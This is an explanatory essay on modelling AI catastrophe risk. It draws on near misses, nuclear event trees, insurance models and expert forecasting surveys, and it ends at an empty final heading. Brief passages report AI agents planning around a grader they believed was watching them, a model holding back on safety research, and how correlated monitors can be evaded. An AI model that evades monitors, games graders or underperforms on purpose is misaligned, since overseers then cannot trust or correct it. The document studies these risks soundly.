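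It can be rational to relax a little after surviving. Suppose a rocket's design is equally likely to be sound, with a 1% chance of failure per flight, or faulty, with a 20% chance. The risk of failure on the first flight is 10.5%. If all we learn is that the rocket came back, the risk for the next flight falls to 9.5%, because a sound rocket was more likely to survive. Now suppose it came back with a damaged seal, which happens on 5% of flights with a sound design and 50% with a faulty one. The design is then 91% likely to be faulty, and the risk for the next flight rises to 18%. People who treat a near miss as a success lower their estimate of the risk slightly because the rocket survived, but fail to raise it much more because of the damage.

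*How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, 2012) found that people took more precautions if they saw a near miss as a disaster that almost happened, and fewer if they saw it as one that did not happen. The pattern held for hurricanes, Caribbean cruises and deep-water oil drilling. The Hugging Face break-in fits both descriptions equally well, because the agents altered no public software but may have been able to.

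NASA repeated its mistake with the shuttle Columbia, which broke up in 2003 after a piece of foam damaged its wing. ScienceBlog reports that foam had struck shuttles on at least seven earlier launches. It also describes Peter Madsen's finding that NASA recorded near misses better when its leaders stressed safety and the project's importance. Columbia flew in a period when people reported few near misses.

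### Building up a reactor accident from its parts

The nuclear industry could not wait for enough meltdowns to calculate how often they happen. In the Reactor Safety Study of 1975, US researchers instead broke an accident into smaller failures that people could observe, estimated how likely each one was, and combined the estimates (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026, *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*).

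The study used two kinds of diagram. An *event tree* starts with something going wrong, such as a burst pipe, and branches according to whether each safeguard works. A *fault tree* starts from the bad outcome and works back through the combinations of broken parts and human errors that could cause it. The study put the chance of a melted core at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. In 1978, reviewers approved of the method but said the study had greatly understated the uncertainty. Power reactors worldwide have now run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years, and at least five cores have melted, in three accidents. This suggests that the reviewers were right about the uncertainty, although it isn't a clean test because the study covered only US designs.

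Once engineers have an event tree, they can use it to score *precursors*, events that went part of the way to a meltdown. Take a simplified reactor whose core melts only if four things happen in turn:

| Step | Chance |
| --- | --- |
| The plant loses its outside power supply | 1 in 20 per year |
| The emergency generator fails to start | 1 in 50 |
| A backup pump fails | 1 in 20 |
| The crew fail to restore cooling in time | 1 in 5 |

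Multiplying these gives one meltdown per 100,000 reactor-years. Suppose a storm cuts the power and the generator fails to start, but the backup pump works. Nobody is hurt and the core is undamaged. A meltdown would have required two more steps, so the event's score is 1/20 × 1/5, or 1 in 100.

If the table is right, 100 such reactors should have about one outage with a failed generator in ten years. If they have five, engineers should suspect that the table is wrong, because the chance of five or more is only 0.4%. With a score of 1 in 100 for each, the five events imply one meltdown per 20,000 reactor-years, a rate five times the original estimate.

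A count of meltdowns would have shown none of this. The chance of no meltdown in those ten years is 99% at the original rate and 95% at the higher one, so a clean record would be little evidence of which rate was right. Precursors are useful because they happen often enough to count and they show which step is weaker than people thought.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has scored events this way since 1979. It calls an event a precursor if the score is at least 1 in a million, and a significant precursor if the score is at least 1 in 1,000.

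A minor incident can reveal failures that later cause a disaster. In 1977, a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio, and the operators misread the situation and shut off emergency cooling. The reactor was at only 9% power, and somebody noticed the valve after about 20 minutes. An engineer at the company that had designed the reactor urged the company to send operators new instructions, but none reached Three Mile Island, which had a similar reactor. In March 1979, a valve stuck open there too, and the operators made the same mistake with the reactor at nearly full power, and about half the core melted.

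### The flood at Fukushima

Multiplying the chances of separate failures works only if the failures are independent, or if the model allows for whatever links them. Two generators that each fail to start one time in 50 will both fail one time in 2,500 if nothing connects them, but if they are in the same basement, a flood there will disable both.

That is roughly what happened at Fukushima Daiichi in March 2011. An earthquake cut the plant's outside power, and the emergency generators started as intended and ran for most of an hour before a tsunami arrived. The plant's operator, TEPCO, had planned for waves of up to 5.7 metres. The main reactor buildings stood on ground about 10 metres above the sea, and the water reached about 14 metres. It disabled 12 of the site's 13 emergency generators, much of the switchgear and many of the batteries, and three reactor cores melted.

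Engineers call this a cliff edge. A wave slightly below ground level would have damaged the pumps on the shore but left most of the generators dry. The actual wave, a few metres higher, knocked out nearly every source of power at once. Nobody could have foreseen this from the generators' record, because they had worked perfectly earlier that afternoon.

Evidence beyond Fukushima's own record pointed to the danger. In 2008 TEPCO's calculations showed that a tsunami of over 15 metres was possible, and geologists had found sand far inland from a great tsunami in the year 869. In December 1999 a storm drove water over the defences of the Blayais plant in France and flooded rooms that held safety equipment, and the French then strengthened their flood defences. But Blayais was a useful precursor for Fukushima only to someone who thought a storm in France and an earthquake in Japan could disable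 a plant in the same way. The cliff-edge argument is right that a system's own record can be clean up to the edge, but at Fukushima other evidence made the edge predictable.

### Small failures in aviation

Airlines have probably been more successful at learning from small failures than any other industry. In December 1974, a TWA jet approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had narrowly missed the same mountain after a similar misunderstanding. United had warned its own pilots, but it had no good way to warn TWA's.

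In 1976 the US government set up a confidential reporting system to close that gap. Pilots send reports to NASA, which removes their names and has no power to punish them. A pilot who reports an unintentional breach of the rules can usually avoid a penalty for it. Deaths have since become very rare. From February 2009 to January 2025, no major US airline had a crash that killed more than one passenger. Reporting doesn't explain all of the decline, because engines, training, weather forecasts and collision alarms improved too. But many of those improvements depended on somebody knowing what had nearly gone wrong.

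Knowledge at Wharton quotes Robert Mittelstaedt, a pilot who writes about business failures, on how unusual aviation's investigations are. Investigators document crashes and near misses in great detail, but companies that make a costly mistake without breaking the law rarely face a formal investigation.

Even the aviation industry can ignore its own data. In January 2025 an airliner and an army helicopter collided near a Washington airport, killing 67 people. Investigators then reviewed records for the area from October 2021 to December 2024 and found 85 times when a helicopter and an airliner had come within about 460 metres of each other horizontally and 60 metres vertically.

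Small failures were informative in these industries when they shared a cause with the large one. The United crew had the same misunderstanding that killed the people on the TWA flight. An unrelated failure, such as a delayed suitcase, would not have helped predict the crash. Enough planes also had to fly the same routes under the same rules for one crew's mistake to be relevant to other crews. People had to report failures that nobody else had noticed, which they won't do if they expect to lose their jobs. Somebody with authority also had to act on the evidence. NASA did not, and launched despite having directly relevant evidence about the O-rings.

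### Pricing a disaster without past losses

Insurers have to price disasters that a customer has never had. For hurricanes and earthquakes they use *catastrophe models*, which rely on three kinds of information in place of the missing record of losses. Scientists estimate how often storms of each strength will strike. Insurers list the buildings in the way and what they are worth. Engineers estimate how much of a building's value a given wind or flood will destroy. Here is a simple version for one coastal town.

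| Storm | Chance per year | Property in its path | Share destroyed | Loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Moderate | 10% | $2 billion | 2% | $40 million |
| Severe | 2% | $5 billion | 10% | $500 million |
| Extreme | 0.2% | $10 billion | 40% | $4 billion |

Multiplying each loss by its yearly chance and adding the results gives an expected loss of $22 million a year. Suppose the town has had two moderate storms in the past 20 years and nothing worse. An insurer who relied on that record would expect losses of $4 million a year, less than a fifth of the model's figure. This mistake is easy to make because a 20-year record has a 64% chance of containing no severe or extreme storm.

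The model can do better than the town's own history because it uses knowledge from storms in other towns and from engineers who have seen what wind does to similar roofs. But it gives an insurer no information about a hazard that nobody put into it.

Before the attacks of 11 September 2001, US insurers generally covered terrorism in ordinary commercial policies without charging separately for it. The costliest terrorist attack until then had cost insurers roughly $1 billion, and the 11 September attacks cost them more than $30 billion. Warren Buffett, whose company Berkshire Hathaway is a large insurer, told shareholders that the industry had based its prices on past losses when it should have considered how much it could lose. The buildings, their value and the number of people who worked in them were all known before the attacks.

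Reinsurers, the companies that insure insurers, then began to exclude terrorism, and ordinary insurers followed. Aviation insurers gave airlines a week's notice that they would cut cover for harm to people on the ground from war and terrorism. Trout and colleagues recount that major construction projects stopped and airlines could not fly until governments stepped in. In November 2002 the US government agreed to pay a large share of the losses from any future attack. So some of the damage from an unprecedented event came from how people reacted once they no longer trusted the old estimates.

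### Attempts to insure and model AI

Trout and colleagues see a similar danger in AI. They argue that most of insurers' exposure to AI agents is in policies that don't mention AI and aren't priced for it. They estimate that a disaster that did about $100 billion of direct damage could cost the US economy several trillion dollars if insurers and investors suddenly pulled out. Trout works for a company that insures AI agents, and several co-authors work for insurers, so they have a commercial interest in a larger market. But the example of terrorism cover supports their concern about a sudden withdrawal.

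Insurers also worry that many customers could make claims at once. Suppose an insurer has 1,000 policies, each with a 1% chance per year of a $1 million claim. If the claims are independent, it will pay about $10 million a year and very rarely more than $20 million. If all 1,000 customers instead rely on the same AI model, which has a 1% chance per year of a flaw that harms every one of them, the average cost is still $10 million a year, but the insurer will pay nothing in most years and $1 billion in a year when the flaw occurs. According to Trout and colleagues, three companies supply the models for over 80% of business uses, so this kind of shared dependence is realistic.

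They think private insurers could pay for catastrophes up to the low tens of billions of dollars. For anything larger, they sketch several arrangements:

- AI developers could form a *mutual*, an insurer that its own customers own, as nuclear operators have done. Each member would have a reason to check that the others were being careful.
- Investors could buy *catastrophe bonds*, which pay good interest but lose some or all of their value if a specified disaster happens.
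- Legislators could write special liability rules, so that developers bear more of the cost of the harm they cause.
- Governments could cover the losses beyond what all of these can pay.

Trout and colleagues accept that nobody can insure against human extinction, since nobody would be left to pay or collect. They hope that insurers who cover smaller disasters with similar causes will make the largest ones less likely. There is a good precedent in anaesthesia, where researchers used insurers' records of malpractice claims to develop safer practices that helped to sharply reduce deaths. But anaesthetists treat similar patients with similar drugs year after year, while AI agents are improving so fast that Trout and colleagues expect a pricing model based on past claims to always be out of date. They would price policies partly on test results.

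All these arrangements need some estimate of how often disasters will happen and what they will cost. Carpenter and colleagues adapt a standard tool from insurance, the *compound Poisson model*. Events arrive at random at an average rate of λ (lambda) per year, and each causes a loss Z. The total loss after t years is

X(t) = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N,

where N is the number of events so far. If the average loss is ξ (xi), the expected total is λ × ξ × t.

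Suppose AI causes 20 recorded incidents a year that cost $10 million each, or $200 million in total. Suppose also that an imagined disaster, which has never happened, would cost $500 billion and has a 1 in 200 chance of happening each year. That adds $2.5 billion a year to the expected loss, so more than 90% of the total comes from an event with no record. Carpenter and colleagues assume that an analyst who doesn't write scenarios still notices such a risk with probability π. This analyst's estimate will on average be too low by (1 − π) times the disaster's expected yearly loss. If π is 20%, that is $2 billion a year here.

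US terrorism insurance offers a precedent for estimating the rate and the loss. In a government questionnaire, insurers had to estimate their losses from property damage, interrupted business and injured workers if a car bomb went off at a particular street corner in Atlanta at 11 a.m. on 19 September 2023. The scenario specified 100 pounds of TNT, 15,000 curies of radioactive caesium and the direction of the wind. Carpenter and colleagues want equally detailed AI scenarios, written by an agency working separately from the underwriters. The underwriters would update their estimates from real events as well as the scenarios, and the agency would publish the combined results before starting another round. Keeping the two groups apart should make it less likely that a vivid scenario gets a high probability just because its writers believe in it.

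This is a sensible way to look beyond past losses, but nobody can check the answers, as Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge. The simplest version of their model assumes that the underwriters' errors average out to zero, so the errors make the estimates less precise but do not bias them. That is optimistic, because the underwriters could all be too frightened or all too complacent, and asking more of them would not help. The Atlanta exercise also told insurers to assume a bomb and asked only about the losses. It did not ask how often somebody would set one off, which is the harder question for AI.

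The model doesn't handle a threshold easily either. With a constant rate, a disaster is as likely this year as next year, whereas the cliff-edge argument implies that the rate jumps at the threshold. Carpenter and colleagues consider risks that begin later, but an analyst would still have to get the starting date from another source.

### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

Jackson and colleagues held a workshop with 22 experts to find out what prevents people from modelling AI risks the way the nuclear industry models reactor risks. Many of the obstacles concern data. Incident reports often omit what the AI contributed, so it's hard to tell whether an attack would have succeeded without it. As more attackers use AI, fewer attacks without it will be available for comparison. Benchmarks show that a model has an ability, but not how often people will use that ability to do harm.

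Links between causes also become harder to account for as a model grows. A model with five uncertain quantities has ten pairs that might be related, and one with ten has 45. Most AI risk models assume that their quantities are independent, which Jackson and colleagues say is rarely justified. Wrongly assuming independence can cause a large error, as at Fukushima, where one tsunami disabled nearly all the backup generators.

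Better data would reduce these problems, but it can't fully make up for the differences between AI and a reactor. Reactor engineers know roughly how a core can melt, because it has to overheat and there are only so many ways to lose cooling. Jackson and colleagues point out that the classical methods assume people can identify most failures in advance, whereas a general-purpose AI system can fail in ways nobody has listed. An event tree for AI will therefore leave out an unknown share of the danger. Analysts could still score an incident against the known paths, as long as nobody treated the total as the whole risk.

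AI systems also change too quickly for this kind of counting. The precursor calculation above used 1,000 reactor-years from reactors that changed little. Suppose an analyst had drawn an event tree for an AI attack on a company in the summer of 2026, with one step for getting through a hardened network unaided. The UK institute's tests would have supported a probability for that step near zero for GPT-5.6 Sol and near one, at least with no defenders present, for the Astra models that followed within months. The analyst would then have had to recalculate everything further along that branch.

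The most important difference is that an AI system, unlike a generator, may respond to its safeguards. Suppose three monitors each miss 10% of dangerous actions. If their misses are independent, all three will miss one action in 1,000. But an AI trying to avoid detection can look for actions that all three miss, and then the calculation no longer holds. OpenAI's agents, for example, planned around a grader that they believed was watching them.

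Terrorism is a closer comparison than storms or reactors, because terrorists also choose their targets according to the defences. Guarding one building may send them to another, so past attacks are a poor guide to where the next one will be. Insurers can estimate the damage a bomb would do much better than how often bombs will be used, which is one reason the US government still shares the risk with them. Terrorists usually have no role in the defences, though, whereas AI companies increasingly use AI systems to monitor and evaluate other AI systems.

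Scoring the Hugging Face break-in as a precursor, for example, would mean listing what stood between it and widespread tampering with software. The agents may already have had the access they needed, in which case the main remaining barrier was that they had no reason to tamper. Engineers can measure how often a backup pump fails, but nobody has a comparable figure for how often an agent with that access would have a reason to use it. If the probability were 1 in 10, the break-in came extremely close to a disaster, but at 1 in 100,000 it would fall far below the nuclear regulator's threshold for a significant precursor.

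## How forecasters estimate a catastrophe that has no precedent

Nobody can yet fill in an event tree for AI with probabilities that other people trust, so some researchers ask people directly for the probability of catastrophe. The Forecasting Research Institute does this regularly through its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a three-year survey of AI experts, members of the public and *superforecasters*, people with a record of accurate short-range forecasts in tournaments. The objections to such probabilities described earlier still apply, but the answers show how informed people reason from recorded harms to an unprecedented one, and what would change their minds.

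### Fifty deaths and 800 million

In Wave 9 of the LEAP survey, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026, respondents estimated the chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports medians of 62% for experts, 70% for superforecasters and 35% for the public. Experts and superforecasters both thought that such an event, if it happened, had a 25% chance of coming by 2031 and a 50% chance of coming by 2035. For the median expert, this implies an overall chance of about 15% by 2031 and 31% by 2035. Experts and superforecasters most often expected the cause to be a cyberattack or an error introduced by AI into critical infrastructure.

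No chatbot or AI agent is known to have killed 50 people in one event, so these forecasters clearly don't treat the worst incident so far as a ceiling. Superforecasters have usually been the sceptics about AI catastrophe, yet they were slightly more confident than the experts that a much worse incident is coming. (Anyone who counts the Boeing 737 MAX's flight-control software as AI would say that an event of this size has already happened.)

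The same survey asked about a catastrophe in which AI directly causes the deaths of more than 10% of humanity within five years. Forecasters also had to assume either slow or rapid AI progress up to 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is only a capable assistant to human workers, while in the rapid one it can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

| Median expert's chance of an AI catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
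| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| If progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| With no assumption about progress | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| If progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Forecasters estimated that rapid AI progress would make a catastrophe about five times as likely by 2050 or 2100, and about twelve times as likely by 2030. Optimists and pessimists gave the same main reason: faster progress leaves governments and society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether a disaster would kill as many as 10% of humanity. Some held a hopeful version of the gradual-escalation view, expecting smaller events to come first and push governments to adopt protective measures.

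The median expert also attributed a larger share of this century's global catastrophic risk to AI if progress is rapid, about 67% compared with roughly 30% if it is slow. Forecasters who chose a high share argued that AI is becoming so entangled with everything else that a catastrophe without it is hard to imagine. Those who chose a low share thought the dangers unrelated to AI were substantial by themselves.

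### The severities in between

Many disasters could fall between 50 deaths and 800 million, which differ by a factor of 16 million. In September 2026 the institute launched the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), a public dashboard on which AI models make the forecasts. It covers part of this range.

The institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) explains that each of AIRO's intermediate thresholds is a total amount of harm from AI-related incidents over a period, whether through deaths, illness or economic damage. Unlike LEAP's smaller event, these thresholds add up many incidents, so a large number of small harms could reach one without any single disaster. The two also weigh deaths against damage differently. One AIRO threshold is 100,000 deaths or $220 billion of damage, which equates one death with $2.2 million. LEAP's threshold of 50 deaths or $100 billion works out at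 $2 billion per death, so its death and damage criteria describe events of very different sizes.

Losses might reach the financial half of AIRO's threshold without anything that looks like a disaster. In LEAP Wave 9, the median expert expected yearly cybercrime losses reported to the FBI to rise from $21 billion in 2025 to $46 billion in 2031 even if AI progress is slow. Interpolating between the published figures gives a total of around $217 billion for 2026 to 2031. If AI were responsible for most of that, ordinary fraud in one country would nearly reach the threshold by itself.

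On 10 September, *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026) put the probability of a catastrophe that kills at least 10% of humanity, with AI as the immediate cause, at 0.01% within 12 months, 0.47% by 2030, 6% by 2050 and 12.3% by 2100. Each figure is the median of four models' forecasts. According to the project page, each model does its own research online and submits a short rationale with its probabilities.

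AIRO's 6% by 2050 is three times the LEAP experts' 2%. The summer's incidents, which came after Wave 9 and before AIRO, may not explain the difference, because the respondents also differed and the choice of respondent matters a lot. Among the four models, the 2050 forecasts ranged from 1.5% for Claude Opus 5, below the human experts' forecast, to 7.5% for GPT-6 Astra.

AI models can hold back on a task, as GPT-6 Astra did on some of OpenAI's safety research, so it may also seem odd to ask them how dangerous AI is. But Astra gave the highest of the four estimates.

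The experts' two answers can be used to roughly estimate the risk at severities in between. A 62% chance of at least one event by 2050 corresponds to an average of 0.97 events over that period, and a 2% chance to 0.02. If one Pareto curve runs through both points, its exponent a is about 0.23. The last column of this table starts from the same 62% but uses Clauset's exponent for wars, 0.53.

| Deaths in one event by 2050 | Curve through the experts' two answers | Curve with a tail like that of wars |
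| --- | --- | --- |
| At least 50 | 62% | 62% |
| At least 100,000 | 15% | 1.7% |
| At least 1 million | 9% | 0.5% |
| At least 800 million | 2% | 0.015% |

War deaths have a very heavy tail, yet a similar curve for AI harms gives a probability of catastrophe over a hundred times lower than the experts' estimate. Perhaps the experts think AI harms have an even heavier tail than wars. They may instead see an AI catastrophe as the result of a separate process, such as a system that passes a threshold and then takes over, rather than as a very large incident. In that case, most of their 2% has little to do with the incidents at the top of the table. Or they may be bad at estimating small probabilities and have picked 2% because it sounds low. We can't tell from the calculation which explanation is right. The calculation also treats the smaller event as 50 deaths, although $100 billion of damage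 would count too.

Another survey asked about outcomes of intermediate severity and got high estimates. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, 2026) reports on a *Delphi study*, in which experts answer the same questions over several rounds and can revise their answers after seeing the group's. In late 2025, 272 experts rated 24 kinds of AI risk. They counted an outcome as catastrophic if, for example, it killed more than a million people or caused more than $100 billion in financial loss. According to MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the experts put the chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years at 10% or more for 18 of the 24 risks.

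If those 18 risks were independent, the chance that at least one would turn catastrophic within five years would be at least 85%. If a single event would count under all 18 headings, the chance could be as low as 10%. The LEAP experts' answers imply about 15% by 2031 for an event that needs far fewer deaths to qualify. The surveys are compatible only if the 18 risks overlap almost completely, or if the Delphi experts were counting losses that add up gradually, such as those from fraud. More likely, people who consider 24 risks one at a time give higher numbers than people who answer one question about all of them.

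### Base rates, scenarios and conditional forecasts

Forecasters can estimate the risk of an unprecedented catastrophe in a few ways. Many start with a *base rate*, meaning how often something has happened in comparable past cases. *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes* responds to the objection that modern technology makes this history irrelevant. It argues that none of the many technologies people have developed has caused a catastrophe as the essay defines it, so being a new technology can't by itself raise the estimate for AI far above the base rate. The estimate could be that high if AI resembles the causes of past catastrophes, which include epidemics, famines, wars, invasive species and humans.

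The LEAP experts' estimates of the risk from causes other than AI look roughly consistent with history. Their median estimates were 4.2% for a catastrophe from any cause by 2050 and 2% for one caused by AI. Subtracting one median from another isn't strictly valid, but it leaves about 2.2% over 24 years, or about one catastrophe every 1,100 years. Perhaps one or two events in the past two thousand years were that deadly, and the Black Death is the most likely candidate. The estimate for AI can't be checked against history in this way.

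A forecaster can instead describe a scenario and estimate the probability of each step. In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute found that people who disagreed about the risk of extinction mostly disagreed about four things: how soon AI would far surpass humans, how often AI systems would develop goals that could lead to extinction, whether killing everyone would remain difficult, and how well society would respond. If a catastrophe requires the bad outcome on all four, moderate disagreements about each one multiply into a large disagreement about the total risk. Someone who thinks each bad outcome is 67% likely gets a risk of 20%, about 150 times the 0.13% reached by someone who thinks each is 19% likely.

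The way a forecaster sets up the scenario matters just as much. Suppose that avoiding a catastrophe requires four things to go right, and that each is 95% likely. The chance that all four go right is 81%, which leaves a 19% risk even though the forecaster is optimistic about every step. Whether the outcome is catastrophe or survival, it looks less likely the more things it requires. One reader noticed that the more worried participants began the summary of their own view with the point that survival requires many things to go right. The sceptics' summary of that view left this point out.

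*Conditional forecasts*, such as LEAP's figures for slow and rapid progress, split a hard question into easier ones. If these were the only two possibilities, a person with the experts' figures for 2050 who put the chance of rapid progress at 25% would estimate

0.25 × 5% + 0.75 × 1% = 2%,

which happens to be the experts' overall answer. If new test results then persuaded this person that rapid progress was 60% likely, the estimate would rise to 3.4%. The person could make this change without thinking AI any more dangerous at a given level of ability, and without any incident having occurred. A model that can take over a simulated company network unaided is already more than an assistant, at least in hacking, so the slow scenario should look less likely than it did in May.

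AIRO uses conditional forecasts too. Its models predicted the best AI system's score on a capabilities index in March 2027. Conditional on a score at the 75th percentile of those predictions, their forecasts of a catastrophe by 2030 rose by a factor of 1.42, from 0.47% to about 0.67%. It is still unclear whether AI can do this kind of forecasting well. Alexander (2026) says in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on ordinary questions, but puts conditional questions first among the remaining challenges.

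The method used to combine individual forecasts can also change the result. Samotsvety (2024), a group of forecasters, estimated the chances of various events that might precede an existential catastrophe. Three members put the chance of an unintentional biological or chemical disaster at 10%, 2% and 0.8%. Samotsvety used the geometric mean (multiply the three numbers and take the cube root) and reported 2.6%. The median is 2% and the ordinary average is 4.3%.

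LEAP's headline figures are medians, which hide a minority of much higher estimates. If nine forecasters say 0.1% and one says 50%, the median is 0.1% but the average is about 5%. A government that thinks the forecaster who said 50% might be right should pay attention to the average.

### The events that would change minds

The institute's 2023 study was an *adversarial collaboration*, a joint project between people who disagree. Eleven sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, spent eight weeks with eleven experts worried about AI. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, referred some of the worried experts. Others came through the effective altruism movement, whose members often work on risks from AI. Everyone estimated the chance that by 2100 AI would cause an existential catastrophe, meaning extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers.

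The sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The worried group's fell from 25% to 20%, though many participants said the project's arguments weren't the reason. Lack of effort doesn't seem to explain why the groups stayed so far apart. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant spent 31, and each group could summarise the other's arguments well.

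The two groups mostly agreed that powerful AI was coming. The sceptics gave a 90% chance, and the worried group 88%, that by 2100 AI would outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant fields. They also gave fairly similar chances that AI would do severe harm of some kind within the next thousand years, 30% for the sceptics and 40% for the worried group. But they disagreed about when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future. The worried group's median date was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450.

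The two groups also started from different base rates. Sceptics generally assumed that the world changes slowly, while the worried group thought of the large animals that died out on most continents after humans arrived. The worried group was also more willing to trust theoretical arguments with several steps. One reader thought this might reflect the group's position rather than its temperament, because anyone who predicts a break with history has to argue for it, while a sceptic can point to the history.

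The participants then looked for *cruxes*, questions whose answers would come by 2030 and would change people's estimates of the long-term risk. To rank them, the institute used the *value of information*, which is how much learning the answer to one question is expected to change a forecast of another. A simple version is

chance of the event × change in the forecast if it happens + chance of no event × change if it doesn't,

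with both changes counted as positive. Take a forecaster who puts the risk of catastrophe at 1%. One possible event would raise that to 20%, but has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening. Another would raise it only to 2%, but has a 30% chance. The expected change is about 0.04 percentage points for the first event and 0.6 for the second, so the duller question is about 16 times as informative. (By conservation of expected evidence, the second forecast would fall to 0.57% if the event didn't happen, and that fall contributes half of the 0.6.)

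One of the best cruxes was whether METR or a similar group would find by 2030 that an AI system had dangerous abilities, such as copying itself without help and avoiding shutdown. Theoretical arguments for the risk hadn't moved most sceptics, but they said a real demonstration would. The worried group would be relieved if years of progress produced no such finding. Even so, the institute calculated that learning the answer would on average close only about 5% of the gap between the two sides' forecasts, or 1.2 of the 22.7 percentage points separating the median pair of participants.

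That sounds hopeless partly because the gap is measured in percentage points. A sceptic whose estimate rises from 0.12% to 1.2% now thinks catastrophe ten times as likely, but has closed only about one point of a 20-point gap. The worried group's estimate was about 167 times the sceptic's and is now about 17 times. A government deciding whether an expensive safety rule is worthwhile might well care more about the tenfold rise than about the remaining gap.

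The groups also differed on what evidence would change their minds. The most useful questions for the worried group were mainly about whether researchers could align AI, while those for the sceptics were about lethal technologies and AI systems seeking power. Questions about near-term economic effects, though much debated, were of little use for either group. A surprisingly useful question was whether other members of their own group would change their minds.

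In a separate study, *Conditional Trees*, the Forecasting Research Institute interviewed 24 people, 21 of them experts on AI or existential risk, about which events would shift their estimates. It turned their answers into 75 questions, and eight superforecasters scored each question by how much they would learn from its answer about the risk of extinction. The study defined extinction as AI helping to reduce the human population below 5,000 by 2100. Each score compares the question with a perfect one, whose answer would reveal whether such an extinction happens.

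| Event or topic | Value, as a share of the maximum |
| --- | --- |
| AI causes deaths on a large scale and the response is ineffectual | 6.34% |
| AI systems take away many people's access to money, voting, movement or the internet | 3.55% |
| Revenue from deep learning, the method behind today's AI | 1.68% |
| Developers have to disable an AI that seeks power, at a cost of over $5 million | 1.59% |
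| It becomes feasible to make a pathogen that could cause extinction | 1.37% |
| Best of ten popular questions from existing forecasting sites | 0.28% |

The superforecasters tended to value questions about concrete harms most, while the experts preferred questions about AI's abilities and whether researchers had aligned it. The institute was cautious about this contrast because only eight superforecasters took part, but it fits how the sceptics behaved in the adversarial collaboration. A superforecaster will therefore usually learn more than an expert from a new worst incident.

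Even the best question, though, had only about a sixteenth of the value of a perfect one. It combined an incident with a failure to respond, so the condition wouldn't be met if AI killed many people and governments reacted competently. That seems the right way to ask, because the deaths show what AI can do, but we need the response to see whether people can learn from the incident.

The experts in this study thought extinction was more than twice as likely if certain warning shots occurred than if they didn't. This surprised one reader, because a warning shot might frighten governments into acting and so reduce the risk. But a warning shot is also evidence that the world is more dangerous than people thought, and the experts evidently believed this would outweigh the extra caution. Someone who expects a strong response could reasonably lower their estimate of the risk after the same event.

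### How accurate the forecasters have been

The best test of these forecasters so far is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Existential Risks*, the median expert gave a 20% chance of a global catastrophe by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 9%. The two groups disagreed most about AI. The organisers paid participants for persuading others, but few changed their minds.

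By 2025 the institute could score 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that both groups had badly underestimated AI. These are the average chances they had given to what actually happened:

| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Score on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 21.4% | 9.3% |
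| Score on MMLU, a test of knowledge in many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of understanding long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average of the four | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The forecasters underestimated AI but overestimated green technology, so their error was not a general bias towards slow change. They expected hydrogen from renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and it cost $7.50. Experts expected machines to remove 60 times as much carbon dioxide from the air as they actually did.

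Forecasters have continued to underestimate AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored predictions about the previous 18 months and found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it, as did Todd. Mostly, only the leaders of AI companies were too optimistic, and what they said would happen in six months tended to take between six and eighteen.

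The tournament gives only limited support for the conclusion that superforecasters also underestimate the risk of catastrophe. Over the 38 questions, experts and superforecasters were almost equally accurate, and accuracy had no significant correlation with estimates of long-term risk. The most accurate quarter of participants were not consistently more or less worried than the rest.

This test wasn't very demanding. Individual forecasters failed to beat a simple rule of predicting no change, because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen. Someone who always predicts an uneventful future will do well on such questions until something happens. Accuracy in ordinary years can therefore show that a forecaster is careful with evidence, but it can't identify who would foresee a catastrophe.

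The conditional forecasts show roughly how much the error about speed matters. If the LEAP experts had been certain in May that progress would be rapid, their estimate for 2050 would have been 5% instead of 2%. That is still far below the 20% or 25% that the worried group gave in 2023, though that group was forecasting a somewhat different outcome and a later date. The rest of the disagreement is about what powerful AI would do and how people would respond.

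Being good at forecasting technology may not help much in predicting whether governments will respond to a warning shot, which is a political question. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, reviews *What 2026 Looks Like*, a well-known set of predictions from 2021. The technical predictions mostly held up, such as chatbots developing into agents, but most of those about politics and culture did not. Nardo thinks politics and economics will increasingly determine how AI turns out, so people who were right about capabilities may soon lose their advantage.

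Both groups' numbers are also open to doubt. About 42% of the tournament's experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of superforecasters, and 51% of the experts dropped out before the end, compared with 19% of superforecasters. The experts who stayed may have been unusually interested in extinction. When the institute asked members of the public for the risk of extinction as odds ("1 in …") instead of a percentage, their answers fell by a factor of about a million. An institute employee expected the format to sway experts and superforecasters less, which is plausible, but an effect a thousand times smaller would still turn 3% into 0.003%.

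### Whether the summer of 2026 moved anyone

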